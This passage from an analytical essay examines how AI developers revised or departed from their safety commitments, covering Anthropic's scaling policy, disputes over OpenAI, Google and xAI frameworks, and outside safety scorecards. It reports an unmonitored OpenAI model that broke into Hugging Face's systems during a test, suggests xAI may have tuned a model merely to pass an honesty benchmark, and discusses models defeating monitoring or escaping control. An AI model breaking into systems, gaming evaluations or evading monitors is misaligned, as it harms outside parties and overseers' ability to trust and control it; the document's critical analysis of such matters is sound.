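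Anthropic may well be right about that, and the new policy has a separate entry for the sabotage risks that worried it in February. But it has rewritten the threshold twice since introducing it, as its models were getting closer to it. Crossing the threshold would still have consequences, because the promises to delay would then apply and Anthropic would have to seek outside review of any heavily redacted report. Anthropic is therefore still under some pressure, though less than before, to find that a model hasn't crossed it.

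### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky says he wanted a new policy largely because the old one created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. If testers couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, declaring that it had would force the company to stop training, perhaps for years, while declaring that it hadn't would let work continue as usual. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he expects honest reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically force the company to stop.

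Karnofsky also thought some of the targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood that the weights would then need protection from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing or slowing down almost to a pause. The ASL-4 work therefore lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. People could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement wouldn't take effect.

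By contrast, he counts the work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give answers its developer has blocked, as a partial success. Filters had to work inside Anthropic's products and on its partners' platforms, and staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Busy people in many departments cooperated because the policy had made this a public goal. He hopes the new policy's goals will motivate staff too, because they are more specific and realistic than the old ones. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for his own record than for the world record.

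Karnofsky gives several reasons why a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't help:

- Some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff.
- The evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments. Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A pause in that situation might look like "crying wolf".
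- A company that is winning a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

He still thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has a private document about what those circumstances might be, but has little confidence that he could turn it into a rule.

Other people at Anthropic put more weight on competition. Version 3.0 describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem", in which a cautious company that stops leaves the least careful ones to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic's announcement also cites the unclear evidence, the political mood against regulation, and RAND's view that its highest level of security is "currently not possible". Karnofsky, however, wrote that the change was mainly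 about fixing design flaws, and that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

### The critics, and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. He had been asking about Anthropic's vaguer promise not to advance the state of the art, which he thought it had broken. Employees told him that the scaling policy was different because it was explicit, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds.

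Habryka had also warned staff that Anthropic couldn't protect a model from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly everyone dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. If so, Anthropic's staff were badly wrong about their own company in a field where such mistakes should be fairly easy to avoid. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders have to rely on his memory.

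Karnofsky replied to such complaints that the text had always allowed for revision and that he had expected big changes from the start. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose old comments Habryka had quoted, said he had been answering a different complaint, that the policy didn't state when Anthropic would pause, and he thought it clearly did. Habryka answered that a condition doesn't commit the company to anything if the company can delete it at any time.

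The text partly supports both sides. It contained an exception and a procedure for amendments, but its first sentence called it a commitment, and few people read the exceptions first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also saw the change as a breach of trust. The loss of trust matters even if the new policy is better, because Anthropic is now asking people to believe new promises.

Another objection is that the pressure Karnofsky describes shows that the promise had some force. Anthropic could instead have relieved that pressure by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky gives two reasons why version 3.0 requires outside review only at a very high threshold. The first is that suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because so many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to them. The second is that if a reviewer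 with access to secret details publicly judged the company unreasonable, it would have "relatively little recourse". The second reason is a fear of being judged, though an honest company might also fear an unfair verdict. Anthropic was already trying out such reviews voluntarily, and version 3.2 let the Trust demand one.

The criticism became much louder in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the organisers' charges included the removal of the pause commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness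 as it Goes Public* that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

One charge is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" describes the May 2025 footnote better than it describes version 3.0, which the company announced in a post that listed where the old policy had failed. The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but little about why it changed the policy. The Center had made a more useful argument in AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, which described a vicious cycle in which one company loosens its commitments, AI development speeds up, and every company then has a stronger reason to loosen its own.

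Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's record more generally that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admitted to many mistakes but wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry should slow down.

### What outsiders can check now

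The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave version 3.0 a mixed assessment. Version 3.0 also has a mixed effect on Anthropic's track record.

| Question | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Should Anthropic have paused? | Depended on thresholds and safeguards, with an exception | Depends mostly on Anthropic's view of its rivals |
| Is security strong enough for the most dangerous models? | A demanding standard, mostly undefined | A recommendation to the industry |
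| Has a model crossed the AI research threshold? | Compare it with an entry-level researcher | Compare AI progress with its past pace, or the model with Anthropic's whole research staff |
| Is a safety goal late? | Few goals had dates | The public roadmap gives target dates |
| How dangerous does Anthropic think its models are? | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report every three to six months |
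| Is anything missing from a report? | No general rule | Anthropic must disclose each redaction, since version 3.4 |

Most of the questions in the top half of the table have become harder to answer, while those in the bottom half have become easier. An outsider can now see whether Anthropic publishes on time and meets its goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one goal, on finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could achieve them, and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop anything. Critics cared most about whether the company had gone ahead when it had promised not to, and that has become very hard to determine.

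The AI research threshold may have become easier or harder for outsiders to check. They can follow the general pace of AI progress from public tests, whereas they couldn't follow Anthropic's private judgements about entry-level work. But they can't see Anthropic's unreleased models or how much of the progress is due to automation.

### Which explanation fits

**Competitive cost** explains most of what happened. Anthropic dropped the promise that might have stopped its business for years and kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had found affordable. It also offered to delay if rivals were equally careful, as we would expect from a company worried about competition. But such a company should want a precise condition, so that rivals know what to match, and Anthropic's condition is vague. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that Anthropic can't see its rivals' safeguards well enough, so a precise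 condition might force a costly pause that nobody thought wise. An agreed system of outside inspection would solve this problem, but no single company can set one up.

The old policy also had real faults. Anthropic named them, and Habryka, who had no reason to help the company, had pointed out the most serious one before Anthropic admitted it. Both agree that the security target was unachievable, but they disagree about what Anthropic owed people after promising to meet it. Version 3.0 made some rules stricter, which also supports the explanation that Anthropic was fixing faults in the policy. But faults in the ASL-4 targets don't explain why Anthropic removed the pause commitment altogether. It could have kept a promise to stop if it failed to maintain protections it already had.

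**Blame avoidance** has some support. The most demanding aims remain only as recommendations, with no date and nobody responsible for them, and Anthropic has dropped a promise it expected to be unable to keep. This would be anticipatory blame avoidance, in Hinterleitner and Sager's terms. But the company also added dated goals and made the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for approving each risk report. Its announcement drew attention to its own error by disclosing that it had set requirements it might be unable to meet. Leaders who mainly wanted to hide their mistakes would more likely have left ASL-4 undefined for as long as possible and then chosen an easy definition. Anthropic considered an easy definition and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

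**Legal exposure** fits the timing, because California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, less than two months before version 3.0. But Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, before California passed the law, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. **Secrecy** explains very little, because the promise Anthropic removed was already public. It may explain why, under version 3.4, completely unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

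The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November 2026 suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept the downsides of holding back, and that its objection was to deciding in advance. A developer could object to that because it thinks rigid rules work badly or because it wants to avoid blame for starting a pause too late.

Karnofsky's testimony is the best direct evidence of motive in this case. He was there, he put his name to the change, and his admissions that don't flatter his employer, such as the pressure on its risk assessments, are more believable than praise. METR's clause from 2023 also confirms that he didn't invent the exception for competitors afterwards. But he is an employee defending his own work, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He can also speak only for himself, while the board had to approve the change. He acknowledges that people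 at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, and believes they are all honest. If he is right, there may have been no single motive.

In his post, he worries that policies like this one make people "afraid of admitting mistakes" and reluctant to change things that don't work. He evidently thinks fear of blame affects AI safety, though he uses this to argue for judging revisions on their merits. He objects to embarrassment over promises that turn out to be unwise, but he relies on embarrassment to make the new goals work, since he expects staff to try hard if missing a public goal would embarrass the company.

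Karnofsky's private document on when to pause could provide a partial test of whether Anthropic is resisting a track record. He may be right that nobody can yet write a reliable rule, but he could give a dated copy to the Long-Term Benefit Trust without binding Anthropic. The Trust could then compare any later decision to pause or continue with what he had written. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing to competitors, so competition and secrecy would not explain a refusal well.

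## Comparing promises with conduct: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic departed from its promises mainly by rewriting them in public. Critics of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI more often complain that the company left a promise in place but didn't follow it. Many of these complaints come from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. It looks only for broken promises, so we can't use its list to estimate how often companies keep them.

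The departures also differ in kind. A company can miss a deadline, reinterpret a term, narrow what a promise covers, announce a revision, or drop the promise without telling anyone.

### Missed deadlines

The Seoul commitments called for a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft that month and set itself a deadline of 10 May to finish it. The company missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing The Midas Project. xAI published a fuller version in August. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, says this was six months after xAI's "self-imposed deadline", but it was six months after the Seoul deadline and about three months after xAI's own.

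A missed date is easy to establish but is weak evidence of motive. xAI may have been short of staff or not very interested. Fear of blame is a poor explanation, because xAI named a second date that it could miss, though the Seoul text did not require one.

Google drew more criticism over a report that had no deadline. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report on each significant new model, and at Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that a spokesperson had called the report "forthcoming" a week earlier. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group, the model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but didn't name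 them.

That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it said it had given the institute the model only after the public release. It also named three other testers.

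Google can reasonably argue that it kept the letter of its promises. Neither promise gave a date for the report, so Google could have published it three months late and still claimed to have complied. PauseAI itself accused Google of violating the "spirit" of one commitment. But a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. Secrecy doesn't explain the missing names well, since Google gave several of them to a journalist four months later. Haste would explain the delay even if nobody at Google feared what the report contained.

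Other companies were also late. Fortune noted in the same article that OpenAI released Deep Research weeks before the tool's system card. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 with no safety report. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had made the Seoul promise to disclose what its models can do.

The charge against Meta is much less specific. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen Seoul signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. Mistral is missing from METR's list of published frameworks, and xAI had only its draft. But Meta did publish a framework, and by April OpenAI had said it helped inform OpenAI's own criteria for which risks to track. A company can fail a test of "every component" by leaving out one detail, so this verdict doesn't show that Meta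 broke its promise in any important way.

### Reinterpreted terms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its table of safeguards, those for a model with High cybersecurity ability include protections against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself that nobody asked for, when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The neighbouring column describes the danger that a model able to defeat OpenAI's own monitoring might do great harm "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

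On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* for a new coding model, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In a note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this model did.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the model had gone through its full testing process, and that substitute tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached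 the same conclusion.

OpenAI's documents mostly support the critics:

- The column that lists the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" occur only in the description of the danger.
- The framework lists arguments that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous ability. OpenAI could have made that argument in the required safeguards report, but it treated it as a reason not to need one.
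- OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact, and would not have been adequate for such a report.

One passage is more favorable to OpenAI. In a second table, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI promised a misalignment report for any model with High capability in any tracked category. That could mean every such model, or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

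OpenAI was also inconsistent about uncertainty. It couldn't rule out that the model had High cybersecurity ability, so as a precaution it assumed the model did. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. According to the system card, US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The testers may have been guiding the model, so this doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it should have made OpenAI less confident.

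Calvin thought OpenAI was claiming the framework was ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". A desire to avoid blame would explain that, and so would legal exposure, because California had just made such frameworks binding. Competition might explain why OpenAI didn't delay the launch to build the safeguards. But OpenAI pointed out the problem itself, in a document it knew critics would read. Amending the framework before the release would have been easy and would have avoided most of the argument.

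Google had a similar dispute a week later, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. Gallagher quotes Google's framework as calling for evaluations after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

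The timing is suggestive, but neither it nor the two scores prove anything. A model that reasons for longer will usually score higher, so a fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. But Google's first answer was irrelevant, because the promise depends on how much performance has risen, whichever model is underneath. Its second answer is good if it's true. The passage Gallagher quotes is about running evaluations, which Google could have done without publishing anything, though outsiders can't tell whether it did.

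### Narrowed scope

xAI's August 2025 framework included the honesty rule described earlier, a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK. That benchmark measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. One week after publishing the rule, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold didn't apply.

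The Midas Project replied that a model acting on its own on someone's computer is, if anything, more likely to escape control than a chatbot. xAI might still have had a reasonable case for exempting a coding tool from a test of what models say in conversation, but it should have written the exemption into the rule a week earlier, when it presumably knew the coding model was coming. A company anxious about its record would be unlikely to publish a numerical limit and exceed it within days. xAI seems to have been indifferent to its own rule, which is closer to the neglect behind many unreported drug trials than to a fear of exposure.

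xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and "just below the threshold", which makes sense only if it was the rate of dishonesty. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so 49 per cent is no real evidence that the model is on the right side of the line. xAI may have tuned the model until it scraped through. If that made the model more honest in general, the rule did some good, and if it only taught the model to pass MASK, xAI was gaming the test.

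xAI (2025) reissued the framework under a new name that December, stating that it complied with California's law, and xAI (2026) issued another version in June. A critic therefore has to compare each model with the version in force when xAI released it.

OpenAI narrowed its framework more openly. In the April 2025 revision, it removed persuasion as a tracked risk, explaining that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also split up the model autonomy category. Self-improvement kept its own thresholds, but long-range autonomy became a research topic with no threshold because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Ten months later, in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, for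 which it had neither a threshold nor a good test. OpenAI probably didn't plan this in 2025, but outsiders can't apply the resulting rule.

### Announced revisions

In the same revision, OpenAI set out when it could lower its safeguards because of a competitor. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements if four things are true:

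1. the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
3. its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's;
4. it shares information to back this up.

Suppose Larkmoor adopts this clause, and its filters block 95 per cent of dangerous requests while a careless rival's block 40 per cent. The third condition would let Larkmoor drop to 41 per cent. The first might prevent that, but Larkmoor itself would judge how much the overall risk had risen. We would expect a conditional promise like this from a company worried about competition, and the duty to announce its use makes it easier to check than Anthropic's condition for delaying. However, an outsider would have trouble noticing if OpenAI loosened its safeguards without announcing it.

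*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by AI Lab Watch, said the new version was clearly better, partly because it covered misaligned models inside the company. But it also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The following February, OpenAI reinterpreted the part about internal use, which the post had praised.

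OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, but the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the framework. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained. Four weeks later, the company was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, according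 to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

So the model arrived before the update. OpenAI had expected to update in time but had not promised to. The order still matters because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but some Astra training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could fairly say that those controls were the required safeguards, and that in early August it had not yet judged Astra to be Critical. To check this, we would need to know when it settled on the controls and why it thought they were enough.

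The pause was partly a response to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A senior leader admitting to a bad forecast under his own name counts against the idea that leaders will do anything to hide their errors, although the break-in was already public and left him little room to deny it. If Pachocki had recorded a forecast of the model's abilities before the test, outsiders could also have seen how far off he was.

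### A promise that lapsed without notice

None of these four companies has clearly tried to delete a promise unnoticed, but OpenAI came closest, with a promise about computing power. In July 2023, it pledged to give its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. The team would work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people.

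Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount. It had to draw on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, according to reports cited by Quartz. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The New Yorker later estimated that the team got 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

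One of Fortune's sources said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20 per cent, and gave several possible interpretations. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Due over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 units | 800 units |
| 5% every year | 50 units | 200 units |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 10 units | 200 units |

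If the New Yorker's figure is a yearly share of the same total, OpenAI fell far short on the first two readings and was on schedule on the third. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, so the team could not have received the large final share. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could in principle still spend the computing power on other alignment research. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 doesn't fulfil the promise, because the "roughly 20%" that OpenAI says it uses is a share of the computing power used by the activity it monitors, not of everything OpenAI had secured.

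Competition is the most natural explanation, since a chip that runs alignment experiments can't train the next product at the same time. Nothing in these accounts suggests that leaders wanted to hide a mistake of their own. But because the promise was never clearly defined, even the team couldn't say how much compute it was owed, which protected the leaders whether or not anyone intended it.

### Are precise promises broken more often?

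| Promise | Precision | What exposed the problem | Did the company break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: finished framework by 10 May 2025 | Exact date | The date passed | Yes |
| xAI: dishonesty below 50% | Exact number on a public test | A test score | Yes, unless coding models are exempt |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards | Fairly precise | A note in its own system card | Probably |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power | A number with no way to count it | Insiders who spoke to reporters | Probably |
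| Google: a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date | A missing document | Not by the letter |
| Google: new evaluations for Deep Think | Depends on the word "material" | A jump in public scores | Unknown |

The clearest breaches are of the most precise promises, but we would see that pattern even if companies broke vague promises just as often. Suppose a company makes 100 precise promises and 100 vague ones, and breaks 20 of each. If outsiders catch 80 per cent of the breaches of precise promises and 10 per cent of the breaches of vague ones, they will find 16 and 2 respectively. Even if the company broke 60 of the vague promises, outsiders would find only 6 breaches. A promise to act "as appropriate" may be so vague that nothing the company does would count as breaking it.

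A fairer comparison would start from a list of promises rather than a list of complaints. Wang and colleagues did this for the White House commitments by asking the same questions of every company, but they could only count what companies had disclosed. An auditor with access to internal records could randomly sample both precise and vague promises and find out what happened to each.

This problem affects revisions less, because anyone who compares two versions of a policy will see a change to a vague sentence as easily as a change to a precise one. Companies do seem to revise precise terms more often than vague ones. OpenAI's planned clarification concerns a specific safeguard, and Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold twice. One reason must be that vague terms rarely constrain a company, so it rarely needs to revise them. This is true whether its leaders fear blame, want to save money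 or want to fix a bad rule.

OpenAI's next framework should help distinguish these motives. The company has said it will explicitly tie the misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy. If it also publishes a threshold and a test for that autonomy, the old wording was probably an honest drafting mistake. If it adds the condition without defining long-range autonomy, critics will have lost one of the few rules they could hold it to.

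## Outside scorecards of AI developers

Scorecard makers judge every company by the same criteria, so they also find promises that companies kept, unlike groups that collect complaints. How companies respond to their grades is further evidence about whether they avoid legible track records.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues graded the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each of the thirty questions where its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. If it had done so but not published the fact, it got zero, the same as a company that had done nothing.

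OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed tables and zero in the text. A reader can trace this mistake only because Wang and colleagues published every score.

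The next weakest area, at 34 per cent, was rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. A company that hasn't announced such a reward almost certainly doesn't offer one, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The low average for guarding weights probably partly reflects secrecy, since companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they do it.

High averages can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that generate neither got the points automatically.

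Under the sixth commitment, the only one in which companies promised to publish something, all sixteen reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. We would expect this from Meyer and Rowan's theory, and also from competition, since customers choose models for their abilities. Some of the other eleven, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are also not frontier developers and may have had few results to report.

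The ranking depends partly on how the points are added up. Google beats Microsoft by 77 to 73 per cent if every question counts equally, but Microsoft wins by 74 to 72 if each of the eight commitments does. One reason is that Microsoft got full marks on rewards for outsiders, which is one of the eight commitments but only two of the thirty questions.

### Scoring the wording of safety frameworks

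Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A company could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

Anthropic led with 34 per cent, for the version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment. OpenAI scored 33, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined any company's best passage on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers. But some of the best passages may have been easy to write. Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to companies outside the five frontier developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may face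 less pressure to do what they wrote.

They concluded that vague wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points for it:

- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions. It now referred to an "appropriate governance function".
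- It had also given doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of what would cross one threshold. The new version mentioned only "historical rates".
- xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations. It now wrote that it "may" do so.

These changes removed names, a number and a deadline, as we would expect if the aim was to avoid blame, but lawyers worried about new legislation might have cut the same words.

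The governance scores are more useful for telling the explanations apart. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. But eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Adding a job title to a framework takes almost no effort, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving it out. A company may still have such an executive without mentioning the role in its framework.

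### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblowing policies and lobbying, and sent each company a survey.

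Seven outside experts then graded the companies, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
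| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

The July 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An earlier edition, from late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and none of the others did better than D+, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The July 2025 edition was still the newest one on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

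Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute calls it a C+ in one sentence. Larger changes are also hard to interpret, because the latest edition added a new reviewer and two new indicators, one of which covers major safety incidents. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children, and gave it an F for current harms.

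The institute's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic scored slightly higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, when it still had its pause commitment, and it kept the best grade for safety frameworks. A pause commitment is only one part of one of the six areas, so improvements elsewhere can easily make up for losing it and hide the loss from anyone who reads only the overall grade.

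### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose Larkmoor has done 24 of the 30 things that Wang and colleagues asked about but has published proof of only 12. It scores 40 per cent. A rival that has done only 15 but has published proof of all of them scores 50 per cent, so the less careful company gets the better grade.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies' control over what they disclose makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't check most of what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. In its announcement of the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between the best and worst companies partly to "limited disclosure".

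A low score can also come from a demanding rubric. Stelling and colleagues chose standards that other industries had developed over decades, and called them aspirational. In the AI Safety Index, no company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Nobody has a proven plan for that, so the low grades may be due more to the state of the science than to any one company. Without that area, Anthropic's letter grades average about 2.8, which is a B−.

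Comparing scorecards can help to separate these reasons.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

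Google's fall from 77 to 20 per cent, for example, is mostly due to a change of rubric. The higher score was for whether it had published anything relevant, and the lower one was for how firmly it had committed itself. Stelling and colleagues also put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework describes in more detail how a model might cause a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, which judged companies on much more than their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

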